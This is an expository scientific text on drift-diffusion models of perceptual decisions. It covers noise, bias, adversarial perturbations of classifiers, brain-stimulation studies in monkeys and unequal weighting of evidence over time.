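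Drift variability (η) can come from two sources, which behave differently when someone repeats a decision. Grain in a photograph is external and recurs whenever the photograph is shown. A lapse of attention is internal and can weaken the drift for a whole trial but be gone by the next. Kang, Ratcliff and Voskuilen use double-pass data to separate the two parts. Neither averages away within one long look, but the internal part does over many separate looks at the same input. If η = 1 and each part supplies half of η², one endless look reaches 84 per cent accuracy, while the average of many long looks approaches 92 per cent. Returning to a picture tomorrow can therefore help when looking at it longer today does not, although the error caused by the picture itself will remain.

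### Why slow answers can be the least accurate

Variation in drift explains why a person's slow answers are often their least accurate, even when the instruction and the nominal difficulty of the displays stay the same. This pattern is not evidence against taking time, since people become more accurate when they raise the bound.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that half of the trials have drift 2 and half have drift 0.5, with s = 1, and that the decision maker cannot tell which kind a trial is. With the bound at 1, accuracy is 98 per cent on the easy trials and 73 per cent on the hard ones, so 94 per cent of all errors come from the hard trials. Hard trials also take longer, so errors take 0.90 units of time on average and correct answers take 0.67. Raising the bound to 2 increases overall accuracy from 86 to 94 per cent, but errors still take longer on average, at 3.04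 units against 1.96 for correct answers.

Errors and correct answers take equally long within either kind of trial, as in the basic model. Errors are slower overall because hard trials take longer and produce more errors. Both drifts here are above zero, so slow errors can appear even where accuracy has no ceiling.

In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019) tested whether the pattern holds across species. They gave people and rats the same random-dot task, with the same equipment and trial structure but with dots suited to each species' eyesight. Typical response times were about a second in both species. For each stretch of stable performance, they fitted a line relating accuracy to response time. The average slope was −0.16 across 48 people, whose slower answers were less accurate, and +0.16 across 11 rats, whose slower answers were more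 accurate.

Changes over a session could have produced either result. A person who gets faster and better with practice will have slow errors early and quick correct answers later, even if response time has nothing to do with accuracy on any single trial. Shevinsky and Reinagel therefore also compared each error with the nearest correct answer at the same coherence from at least three trials earlier, and the difference between the species remained.

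The rat results show that the account is incomplete, but they do not refute it. In simulations reported in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference* (Nguyen and Reinagel, 2022), errors were slow when the drift varied between trials and fast when the starting point varied, because a total that starts near the wrong bound can reach it quickly. Large variability in drift with small variability in starting point gave results like those of people, and the reverse gave results like those of rats. Fixed preferences for one side could produce either pattern without any random variation. Several combinations fit the same data equally well, so the simulations identify possible causes of the difference but do not determine the actual cause.

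Sun and colleagues tried to measure the variation in drift, using data from 132 people who each completed 20 sessions of judging whether words had been on lists they had studied. People took 253 milliseconds longer on average to miss a studied word than to recognise one. If differences in drift cause such slow errors, accounting for measured differences should lower the estimate of η. The researchers let the drift on each trial depend on how common the word was, how long ago the person had studied it, whether they had already recalled it, and brain activity recorded from the scalp. In simulated data where these factors were the only source of variation in drift, the estimate of η for studied words fell almost to zero. In the real data it hardly fell, although the measured factors produced variation in drift 81 per cent as large as the original η for those words.

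Sun and colleagues conclude that something besides drift variability also slows errors, and that the model's estimate of drift variability includes its effect. One candidate is a bound that shrinks during the trial, so that people settle for less evidence as time passes. A value of η estimated mainly from slow errors is therefore an unreliable guide to where accuracy will level off. Agreement between two passes measures the repeatable error more directly.

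Sorting answers by how long they took cannot show what extra time does, because the difficulty of the input affects both response time and accuracy. An experimenter has to change the time allowed, or the bound, while keeping the inputs the same. The same is true for language models, whose longest reasoning traces also tend to lead to wrong answers more often.

### Readings that share an error

Frozen noise is one case of a general problem with averaging. Suppose that the clerk in the postal example weighs a parcel on n different scales, and that one workshop calibrated them all with the same slightly inaccurate reference weight. Each reading has an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the private part by n and leaves the shared part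 whole:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.1, the average of 100 readings has a variance of 0.109σ². About nine independent readings would achieve the same variance, so the correlation wastes about nine-tenths of the clerk's work, even though it is hard to notice in any pair of readings. Even a million scales from the same workshop could not give a more precise average than ten independent ones, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ².

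The ρ from the double-pass method can go directly into this formula, because two looks at the same stimulus are two readings with a shared error. At ρ = 0.5, the value for the observer in the depth experiment, an unlimited number of looks at one pair of patches is only as informative as two independent looks. At ρ = 0.37, the value implied by Neri's estimate, the limit is 2.7 independent looks. Voting among repeated answers from one language model to the same question has a similar limit.

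Asking different people helps only if their errors differ. White and Burge found that the repeatable part of the error was very similar in their three observers, who differed mostly in how much internal noise they had. Averaging many people's judgments of the same patches would cancel out the internal noise but leave most of the repeatable error. But three people are a small sample, and they all used the same kind of visual system on the same kind of picture.

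Neurons share errors too. The brain has a great many motion-sensitive neurons, and if their errors were independent, pooling them would make judgements of motion almost perfect. Whether a shared fluctuation does harm depends on its form. If it makes every neuron in area MT fire a little faster, it cancels out when the brain compares neurons that prefer opposite directions. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the fluctuations that no method of reading the neurons can cancel, which are those that change the whole population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. If ε is the variance of these fluctuations, expressed as a change in the stimulus, and I₀ is the information that the neurons would carry without them, the information that remains is

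I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

Adding neurons raises I₀, but I never exceeds 1/ε, much as the clerk's readings are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Frozen noise in a stimulus produces fluctuations of this kind. If the grain in a picture makes an edge look slightly tilted, every neuron that responds to the edge responds to the tilt, and the activity matches what a truly tilted edge would cause. These correlations can be very small in any pair of neurons, so they are easy to miss in recordings even when they limit the information in the whole population.

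An error can also repeat because the brain uses the wrong method. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much apparent noise in behaviour comes from flawed inference. Solving hard perceptual problems exactly takes too much computation, so the brain has to use approximate rules, which respond to details of the stimulus that they should ignore. Those details differ between stimuli, so the answers vary in a way that looks random, even if the neurons carry out the rule perfectly.

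If Beck and colleagues are right, part of the repeatable error in double-pass experiments comes from the observer's method rather than from missing information. A better rule, or more steps of computation, could remove that part without new evidence, but running the same rule again would reproduce it. Researchers cannot tell from agreement between passes whether the flaw is in the picture or in the method. To tell, they need to know how well the best possible observer would do with the same pictures.

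White and Burge tested whether a few simple flaws in how observers judged depth could explain their errors. The correct answer was defined as the depth at the centre of each patch, but observers might have averaged the depth over a wider area, or used the nearest, farthest or most deviant point. None of these rules predicted the observers' answers better than the depth at the centre did. The cause of the errors was more complicated, and it is still unclear how much of the error a better observer could have avoided.

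### Random changes and chosen changes

Grain in a photograph and an attacker's alteration are both fixed in the input, so no number of repeated looks will remove them. But an attacker's alteration can affect the result far more than grain of the same size. For example, a very simple classifier might take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiply each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight of +1 or −1, add up the results and report a cat if the total is above zero.

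If each of the 10,000 pixels becomes one step lighter or darker at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by √10,000, or 100 steps. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel with weight +1 and lighten every pixel with weight −1. Each change then lowers the score by one step, so the score falls by 10,000 steps. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount, but the attacker's change moves the score 100 times as far.

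For d equally weighted inputs, each changed by δ, the ratio of the effect of deliberate changes to that of random ones is dδ to √d·δ, which equals √d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the ratio is about 388. This result depends on equal weights when the attacker faces a limit on the change to each pixel. If one pixel carried all the weight, choosing the direction of its change by coin toss would move the score as far as choosing it deliberately, but in the wrong direction half of the time. When the limit is on the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the √d ratio holds for any weights, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly always almost at right angles to the direction that changes the score most.

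Real image classifiers are not weighted sums, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between one answer and another does not curve too sharply near the image. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) showed that the amount of random noise needed to change a linear classifier's answer is about √d times the smallest change that would do it, which is the distance from the image to the boundary. In tests on modern image-recognition networks, such formulas accurately predicted how well the networks resisted random noise. A network can therefore classify very grainy images correctly and still misclassify an image after a change too faint to see, so testing it on noisy photographs is a poor way to judge its safety from an attacker.

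The drift-diffusion model shows the difference between random and aligned changes. Suppose v = 1 and random changes of a fixed size typically shift the drift by 0.01 in either direction. The accuracy ceiling is then Φ(100), which no experiment could distinguish from 1. With 10,000 equally weighted inputs, an aligned change of the same size shifts the drift by 100 times as much, so u = 1, which cancels the signal.

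An attacker who can change an image only in certain ways falls between random noise and an attacker with full control. Fawzi and colleagues call this the semi-random regime, and model it by letting the attacker pick the worst change within m randomly chosen directions. For a weighted sum of d inputs, this attack has about √(m/d) of the effect of an unrestricted one. With 100 directions out of 10,000, that is a tenth of the unrestricted effect and ten times the effect of random noise.

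Fresh evidence also works more reliably against grain than against an attack. A second exposure of the night scene has new random grain, but it removes an attacker's alteration only if the attacker cannot affect the new picture. A misleading pattern stuck on the object itself will appear in every photograph of it.

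## Biased starting points and biased evidence

Grain in a photograph and an attacker's pattern affect a decision for as long as anyone looks at the picture. Other biases act only at the start. A doctor who reads "probably flu" on a referral note before examining a patient could be biased in either way. If the doctor starts closer to a diagnosis of flu but weighs each symptom fairly, the note has caused a starting-point shift, or head start. If the note makes every symptom look a little more like flu than it should, it has caused a drift shift, or push. A longer examination will overcome the head start if the symptoms favor the correct diagnosis, but it will overcome the push only if the symptoms are stronger than the push.

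### Raising the bound

With a head start, the running total begins at z, which is below zero when the head start favours the wrong answer. The total is then a − z away from the correct bound and only a + z away from the wrong one, and

accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

When z is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula for accuracy with bounds.

The formula follows from a quantity whose average stays constant during the decision. Over a short interval dt, the total changes by a normally distributed amount dx with mean v dt and variance s²dt. For such an amount, the average of exp(−2v dx/s²) is exactly 1. The average of exp(−2vx/s²) is therefore the same at the end of the decision as at the beginning, when it equals exp(−2vz/s²). At the end, the total is +a with probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, so

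exp(−2vz/s²) = P exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P) exp(2va/s²)

Solving for P gives the accuracy. With v = s = 1, raising the bound has these effects:

| Bias towards the wrong answer | Accuracy at a = 1 | Accuracy at a = 2 | Accuracy at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Head start of 0.5 (z = −0.5) | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Push of 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Push of 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

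At the lowest bound, the head start reduces accuracy more than the weaker push does. By a = 2 the push reduces it more, because the head start takes half a unit from the total only once, while the push keeps subtracting. To get back to 88 per cent accuracy against the head start, the decision maker has to raise the bound from 1 to about 1.56, which lengthens the mean decision time to about 1.7. Reaching the same accuracy against the push of 0.5 takes a mean time of 3.05.

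With a fixed viewing time T and no bounds, a head start z changes accuracy to Φ((vT + z)/(s√T)). For the same head start of 0.5 toward the wrong answer, accuracy is 0.31 after a quarter of a unit of time, 0.69 after one unit and 0.96 after four. Accuracy is below chance until half a unit of time has passed, when the signal cancels the head start, and above chance after that.

A cautious decision maker might enlarge the head start along with the bound, and many fitted models express the starting point as a fraction of the distance between the bounds. If the total always starts halfway from the midpoint to the wrong bound, accuracy at the three bounds is 0.64, 0.86 and 0.95, so it still approaches 1, but more slowly than with a fixed head start.

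A head start can also be justified. With v = s = 1, a head start of 0.5 towards "left" amounts to odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is correct if 73 per cent of displays move left. A head start does harm when the expectation behind it is false, or when someone has planted that expectation to mislead.

### Fast answers and slow answers

The two biases affect fast and slow answers differently. A biased starting point affects fast answers most, because a total that starts near one bound can reach it quickly by chance. If the total wanders between the bounds for a long time, its position depends almost not at all on where it started. Biased evidence affects slow answers as well, because it keeps moving the total toward one bound until the answer is given.

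For example, with v = s = a = 1 and a head start of 0.5 for the wrong answer, the model predicts that 29 per cent of answers given after a quarter of a unit of time are right. Accuracy rises to 74 per cent after half a unit, 87 per cent after one unit and 88 per cent after two, the same as without a head start. With a push of 1.5 toward the wrong answer and no head start, 27 per cent of answers are right, however long they take.

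Because real trials also differ in difficulty, researchers create two conditions that favour opposite answers and measure how much choices differ between them, separately for fast and slow answers.

In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues applied this test to three ways of biasing people's judgments of whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line. Some people saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. For others, one kind of line appeared more often (the base-rate condition), or one kind of mistake carried a larger penalty (the payoff condition).

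The researchers first tested which of these methods changed what people saw. In an online experiment, 138 people viewed lines and learned after each line disappeared whether to judge it or reproduce its length. All three methods biased the judgements, with effects of 0.67 standard deviations for the illusion, 0.79 for the base rate and 1.08 for the payoff. Only the illusion clearly changed the reproduced lengths, by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the base rate and −0.12 for the payoff. People who expected long lines, or who lost money by missing them, answered "long" more often without seeing the lines as longer.

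Because people had to wait for a prompt before answering, their response times did not show how long they took to decide. The researchers therefore ran three more experiments, in which a total of 220 people could answer straight away, and sorted the answers into fifths by speed. The biases from base rates and payoffs were very strong in the fastest fifth and weakened as answers slowed, as expected from a head start. The bias from the illusion was about the same at every speed, as expected from a push.

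Fits of the drift-diffusion model, in which both the starting point and the drift could vary between conditions, were less clear-cut. The illusion mainly changed the drift, and longer arrowheads, which strengthen the illusion, changed it more. Base rates and payoffs changed the starting point but also the drift, and in one of the three experiments the payoff changed the drift more than the illusion did. Comparing the fits could therefore distinguish the conditions, but a fit to one condition alone could not have shown whether people saw the line differently or only favoured one answer.

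Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues suggest why an expectation might act like a push toward one answer. If some trials are much harder than others, a decision that has already taken a long time is probably a hard one, and more looking may not settle it. It then makes sense to rely more, as time passes, on which answer is more common or carries a smaller penalty. This growing reliance would bias slow answers as well as fast ones, and would appear in the model partly as a change in drift. The researchers think this explanation needs further testing.

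### A push that people add on purpose

People may also bias their own evidence deliberately. Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, asked 16 people to watch a stream of line textures, 25 per second, and press a button whenever a square appeared. Three-quarters of the trials contained a square. In alternating nine-minute blocks, the researchers penalised either missed squares or false alarms. Penalising false alarms instead of misses raised the median number of misses from 186 to 419 and reduced false alarms from 65 to 12.

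The researchers fitted one model in which the penalties could move the starting point and another in which they could add a push. The second model fitted better for 15 of the 16 people. In the blocks that penalised misses, the estimated signal was 2.39 and the push towards "present" was 2.08. The push was close to zero in the blocks that penalised false alarms.

These estimates imply that when no square was present, the push cancelled about 87 per cent of the evidence for "absent". By the formula for a push weaker than the signal, reaching a given accuracy would then take about 59 times as long. False alarms were still fairly uncommon, partly because the total started much closer to the "absent" bound in both kinds of block.

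Scalp recordings were consistent with the idea that people had adjusted how they processed the textures. Alpha, a rhythm over the back of the brain that researchers associate with reduced sensory processing, was weaker before each trial in the blocks that penalised misses. The strength of faster activity over the visual cortex also predicted the size of the push. These are correlations, so they do not establish that the change in brain activity caused the bias.

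How a bias grows therefore doesn't determine whether a decision maker can remove it. People in the square-detection experiment turned their bias on and off every few minutes as the penalties changed. In the online line experiment, the researchers told people to ignore the arrowheads, but the illusion still biased them.

### When the two look alike

The evidence that the penalties caused a push rather than a head start is weaker than the count of 15 out of 16 makes it look. Kloosterman and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The push model scored 7926 and the head-start model 7938, and the researchers note that both models' predictions look similarly reasonable by eye. They let only one of the two biases vary at a time, so they did not test a mixture like the one that base rates and payoffs produced in the line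 experiments. People pressed the button only for "present", so there were no response times for "absent" to help separate the models.

An experimenter who has only the choices may be unable to tell a head start from a push, however many trials there are. Suppose that every display has the same strength, with v = s = a = 1. A head start of 0.5 gives 64 per cent accuracy when it opposes the correct answer and 97 per cent when it agrees with it. A push of about 0.70 gives exactly the same two figures.

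The two biases would have very different effects on a more careful decision maker. If the bound rises to 3, accuracy is 99 per cent when the starting point favours the wrong answer, and 86 per cent when the evidence is biased towards it. Changing the bound or the viewing time is therefore a better way to distinguish the two biases than fitting choices at one level of caution. Response times and a range of signal strengths also help, but other adjustable parts of the model can account for the difference, as in the simulations of people and rats.

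### Stimulating the evidence and the total

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by creating the bias themselves at a known place in the brain. The experiments with monkeys and moving dots directly test how applying a current affects the brain's evidence, although researchers still have to infer from behaviour where in the decision the current acts.

In an early experiment of this kind, two monkeys answered whenever they were ready, while a weak current stimulated neurons in area MT that preferred one of the two directions. At the sites where the current clearly affected choices, it made decisions for the preferred direction nearly 40 milliseconds faster and slowed decisions for the opposite direction by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other. This slowing is expected if activity for one direction counts as evidence against the other.

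In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (2006), Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen then stimulated LIP, the area thought to keep the running total, at 24 sites in two monkeys. One of the monkeys had taken part in the MT experiment. Each LIP neuron responds to a particular part of the visual field, and the researchers placed one of the two answer targets in the part covered by the stimulated neurons. On a random half of trials, they applied the current from the start of the motion until the eyes began to move.

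The current made the monkeys slightly more likely to choose the target in the neurons' part of the visual field. The effect was equivalent to a 2.1 per cent change in coherence for one monkey and 1.0 per cent for the other. The current also sped up those choices and slowed the opposite ones. On separate trials with a single target and no decision to make, it changed the timing of eye movements by only about a millisecond, too little to distinguish from zero. The current therefore seems to have affected the decision rather than the movement.

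Stimulating LIP affected response times more, relative to choices, than stimulating MT did. At sites where stimulation changed response times by similar amounts in the two areas, stimulating MT shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1 per cent coherence, while stimulating LIP shifted them by only 1.6 per cent. This difference would be hard to explain if stimulation had simply added motion evidence in both areas.

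Hanks and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model in which the current could add to the momentary evidence, the running total or both. For the monkey with data from both areas, the MT current acted like 9.3 per cent extra coherence, with no detectable change to the running total. The LIP current acted like a head start of 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound, with no detectable change to the evidence. In the other monkey, the LIP current acted like a head start of 4.7 per cent.

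The LIP current flowed throughout the viewing period, yet it acted like a one-off head start. If LIP neurons carry the running total of evidence, raising their firing by a fixed amount raises the total by a fixed amount for as long as the current lasts. Raising the firing of MT neurons by the same amount adds a little evidence at every moment, which the brain sums, so the effect grows with time. Whether the effect of an interference grows therefore depends on where it enters the calculation as well as on how long it lasts.

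A rough estimate by the researchers supports this account. They assumed that both currents raised firing by about 5 spikes per second, the increase in MT that would produce the effect seen there. In the first monkey, average firing in LIP rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision. An extra 5 spikes per second is 18.5 per cent of that rise, close to the fitted 16.9 per cent. The researchers call the estimate speculative because the two currents may not have changed firing equally. They used a stronger current in LIP, and the neurons they stimulated there represented the target rather than the dots.

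The fitted values can also be used to predict the effect of greater caution, which the experiments did not test. Suppose the first monkey saw motion of 3.2 per cent coherence opposite to the direction the current favoured. The LIP current would lower accuracy from 62 to 53 per cent at the monkey's usual bound and from 72 to 69 per cent at twice that bound, so the loss would shrink from nine points to three. The MT current would lower accuracy from 56 to 38 per cent at the usual bound and from 62 to 28 per cent at twice the bound. This loss would almost double because the MT current's estimated push is nearly three times as strong as the motion.

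The same current can shift choices by different amounts. In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015) stimulated MT while monkeys performed a visual discrimination task for larger or smaller rewards. The current shifted choices less when a larger reward was available, and control experiments ruled out a change of strategy limited to the stimulated trials. The shift measured under one set of conditions may therefore not predict the shift under another.

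### A further test from the bets

The experiment in which monkeys could take a sure bet is a stricter test of whether MT stimulation changes the evidence. Fetsch and colleagues estimated the effect of the current from the bets alone, then used that estimate to predict how often the monkeys would choose each direction. The predictions closely matched the choices. If the current had only nudged the monkeys' eyes towards one target, there would have been no reason to expect this match.

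The researchers also tried a model in which the current changed how much confidence a monkey required before it turned down the sure bet. This did not improve the fit enough to justify changing the model. The monkeys seem to have applied their usual standard of confidence to evidence that the current had altered.

The monkeys could still tell their better decisions from their worse ones. On stimulated trials, their choices followed the motion more closely when they turned down the sure bet than when the researchers did not offer it. They were detecting the ordinary variation in the evidence from trial to trial, which did not help them subtract the push from the stimulation.

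All of this is inferred from behaviour. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of brain-stimulation research, describes a more direct test, which is to record from LIP while stimulating MT. If the current acts like extra motion, it should change the build-up rate of LIP activity by the same amount as the equivalent motion would.

### Does LIP hold the total?

That test assumes that LIP activity contributes to the decision rather than merely following it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues questioned this assumption by switching neurons off. They first recorded from areas MT and LIP in monkeys judging motion and measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the choice when the stimulus was the same. On this measure, 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. MT neurons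 averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70, so LIP seemed more closely linked to the decision.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 per cent. In three of those sessions, the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, and performance recovered. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either answer.

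The drug had clearly affected LIP, because when the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection less often. Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision-related activity does not appear to be critical for judging motion, and may be a by-product of feedback from other areas or of long training. They argue that the effects of stimulation in earlier experiments need not come from LIP, since current can spread along nerve fibres to connected areas. Hanks and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not rule out some such spread.

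The LIP current affected choices slightly and response times more clearly. But the inactivation experiment could not show whether the monkeys needed more or less time to decide, because the motion lasted about a second on every trial.

Another possibility is that other areas took over when LIP was silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. Silencing LIP also had no clear effect when both targets were in the affected half of the visual field. They acknowledge that areas working in parallel could have made LIP unnecessary for this task.

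*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports a different result in four monkeys. Two judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. Inactivating parietal cortex impaired their decisions, but compensation occurred on two time scales. Before the inactivations, the researchers had mapped the neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them across a broad stretch of the area. An injection that silences only some of these neurons may leave enough active for the monkey to make the decision.

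Fetsch and colleagues saw such recovery in MT. When they silenced small groups of MT neurons with light, the effect on behaviour weakened over tens of minutes as well as within single trials. Finding no effect after an injection that acts for a whole session is therefore weaker evidence than finding no effect right after a sudden change.

The dispute casts more doubt on the claim that LIP holds the total than on the claims about MT. Stimulating MT and silencing it both changed judgements of motion, which is good evidence that MT supplies momentary evidence and that a bias there can act as a push. Stimulating LIP still changed behaviour as a head start would, but the current may have acted through connected areas that hold the total instead of LIP or along with it.

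Katz and colleagues also estimated how much each of the display's seven motion pulses influenced the monkeys' choices. Silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven roughly evenly. Silencing LIP did not make the monkeys rely more on early or late pulses, as it might have done if LIP alone had stored the earlier evidence.

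## Accumulators that weigh evidence unequally

The drift-diffusion model adds up evidence over time, giving it equal weight whenever it arrives and whichever answer it favours. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports strong evidence that monkeys, people and rats do add up evidence, but equal weighting is more doubtful. A decision maker may forget early evidence (leak), ignore late evidence after reaching a bound (early commitment), or give extra weight to evidence for whichever answer is ahead (self-reinforcement).

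These departures matter most when an input misleads for only part of the time. Suppose that the signal is v = 1 for four units of time, with s = 1, and that an attacker adds a push of 2 against the correct answer during one of those units. With equal weights, the push takes 2 from the total whether it comes first or last. With unequal weights, its timing can decide the outcome:

| Weighting of evidence | Accuracy with no push | Push in the first unit | Push in the last unit |
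|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Leak (rate 1) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Early commitment (bound at 1) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Self-reinforcement (rate 1) | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

### Forgetting early evidence

In a leaky accumulator, the total drains away in proportion to its size, at a rate λ:

dx = (v − λx) dt + s dW

Evidence that arrived a time t ago keeps only a share exp(−λt) of its original weight. With λ = 1, evidence from three units ago counts for 5 per cent of what it did at first. For a fixed viewing time T,

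accuracy = Φ((v/s)√((2/λ) tanh(λT/2)))

As T grows, tanh approaches 1 and accuracy levels off at Φ((v/s)√(2/λ)). An accumulator without a leak would reach the same accuracy at time 2/λ.

The leak limits harm in the same way. Against a constant push of 1.5, with v = s = λ = 1, accuracy levels off at 24 per cent instead of falling towards zero. The leak also erases the effect of a push that has ended, so an early push hardly matters in the table. A late push does much more damage, so an attacker who knew about the leak would save the misleading evidence until just before the decision.

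Usher and McClelland (2001) tested how people weight early and late evidence by inserting a brief pulse of contradictory evidence at different points in a stream that otherwise favoured one answer. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* reports that the participants differed strongly. Some were influenced more by late pulses, as expected if the accumulator leaks, others were influenced more by early pulses, and a third group weighted the evidence about equally.

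### Ignoring late evidence

Accuracy can level off with more time either because the accumulator leaks or because the decision maker commits early. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*. Two monkeys watched moving dots for a random time between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds and could answer only afterwards. Accuracy followed the square-root rule up to about 420 milliseconds and improved more slowly after that. A leaky accumulator with a time constant (1/λ) of about 300 milliseconds and an accumulator with a bound both fitted this curve well, but a formal comparison favoured the bound.

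On long trials, the model with a leak predicts that choices depend on the latest evidence, while the model with a bound predicts that they depend on the earliest. Kiani and colleagues examined 1,811 trials that lasted more than 700 milliseconds and had 0 per cent coherence. Early chance drifts in the dots influenced the monkeys' choices more than later ones did.

In a more direct test on one monkey, the researchers then changed the coherence by 3.2 per cent for 200 milliseconds on each of 18,017 trials. These pulses were too weak to stand out from the ordinary variation in the dots. Across all trials, they shifted choices by the equivalent of 1.3 per cent coherence. On trials of 700 milliseconds or more, the latest quarter of the pulses shifted choices by the equivalent of −0.1 per cent and the quarter before that by 0.2 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.4. The monkey seems to have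 decided before those pulses arrived.

When decisions end early, a late push does almost no harm, but an early push is very damaging. In the table's example, 75 per cent of decisions end during the first unit of time, while the push is on, and 88 per cent of those are wrong. Showing the decision maker more unbiased evidence afterwards doesn't correct them. Raising the bound to 2 helps, because only 24 per cent of decisions then end during the push, and overall accuracy rises from 27 to 66 per cent. A higher bound can therefore overcome a push that is stronger than the signal, provided that the push stops.

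### Favouring the answer that is ahead

Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *Neural Activity in Macaque Parietal Cortex Reflects Temporal Integration*, had earlier used pulses of background motion in the reaction-time task. Wong, Huk and colleagues describe the design in *Neural circuit dynamics underlying accumulation of time-varying evidence during perceptual decision making*. Each pulse lasted 100 milliseconds, began at a varying delay after the dots appeared, and ran either with the dots or against them. In Huk and Shadlen's model, a pulse had the strength of about 10 per cent coherence.

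The researchers had trained the monkeys to judge the dots and ignore the background, but the background pulses affected their decisions anyway. A pulse in the same direction as the dots made the monkeys choose that direction more often and faster, and a pulse in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. The pulses also changed the firing of LIP neurons for several hundred milliseconds, long after the pulses had ended, as expected if those neurons reflect a running total.

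Later pulses influenced the neurons less, which equal weighting does not predict. (*Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* gives the opposite result, that late pulses had more influence, but Huk and Shadlen both co-wrote the paper with Wong.) A bound could explain the weaker influence, because on some trials the decision is over before a late pulse takes effect. Wong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on Wang's 2002 model of a brain circuit.

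Wang's circuit has two groups of simulated neurons, one for each direction. Each group excites itself through slow connections and inhibits the other. If one group becomes slightly more active, it excites itself further and suppresses the other more, so the difference grows. The circuit eventually settles into a stable state, called an attractor, in which one group fires strongly and the other weakly. New input has less and less effect as the circuit approaches that state. The state can persist after the input ends, which lets the circuit store its decision.

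Wong and colleagues reproduced the weaker effect of late pulses with this circuit, even though they excluded simulated trials in which the decision ended before the pulse began. They also predicted that the second of two back-to-back pulses would have less effect than it would alone. It is unclear from the monkeys' data which explanation is right, since a bound and an attractor both give early evidence more weight. Part of the imbalance may arise before any accumulation, because neurons in MT also give more weight to early motion.

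The simplest mathematical version of self-reinforcement reverses the sign of the leak:

dx = (v + λx) dt + s dW

Evidence now grows by a factor of exp(λt) in the time t after it arrives. This is how a short early push can outlast its cause. Suppose that a push of strength u starts at time zero and stops at time D, and that all the evidence after D is honest. By a later time T, the push has contributed −u(exp(λT) − exp(λ(T − D)))/λ to the total, and the signal has contributed v(exp(λT) − 1)/λ. Both contributions keep growing at the same exponential rate, and for large T the ratio of the push to the signal settles at

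(u/v)(1 − exp(−λD))

If this ratio is above 1, the average total moves toward the wrong answer and never reverses. In the table's example, with u = 2 and v = λ = D = 1, the ratio is 1.26. Accuracy is 34 per cent at T = 4 and levels off at 35 per cent, however much evidence favouring the right answer follows. With equal weights, accuracy would approach 100 per cent.

Without a push, self-reinforcement and leak give exactly the same accuracy at the same rate λ, but a leaky total stays small while a self-reinforcing total grows without limit. If a decision maker treats the total's size as a measure of certainty, leak will keep their confidence low, and self-reinforcement will make them sure of the answer even when an early accident determined it.

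### After a choice

People also favour an answer once they have openly chosen it. In *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed people two 750-millisecond displays of moving dots, with two seconds between them. The researchers chose each direction separately, within 20 degrees of a reference line. On the trials they analysed, people reported after the first display which side of the line the dots had moved on. After the second, people estimated the average direction of the two displays. The displays were equally strong, so they should have counted equally whatever the first answer was.

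People gave the second display more weight than the first when it agreed with their choice, and less when it disagreed. They were also better at telling nearby directions apart, such as 10 and 20 degrees, when those directions were on the side they had chosen. A simpler model, in which choosing an answer shifts later estimates towards it by a fixed amount, could not explain this, although it fitted the estimates well overall and some people did seem to have such a shift. The effect also followed people's choices more closely than it followed the actual direction of the first display, which suggests that the choice itself caused it.

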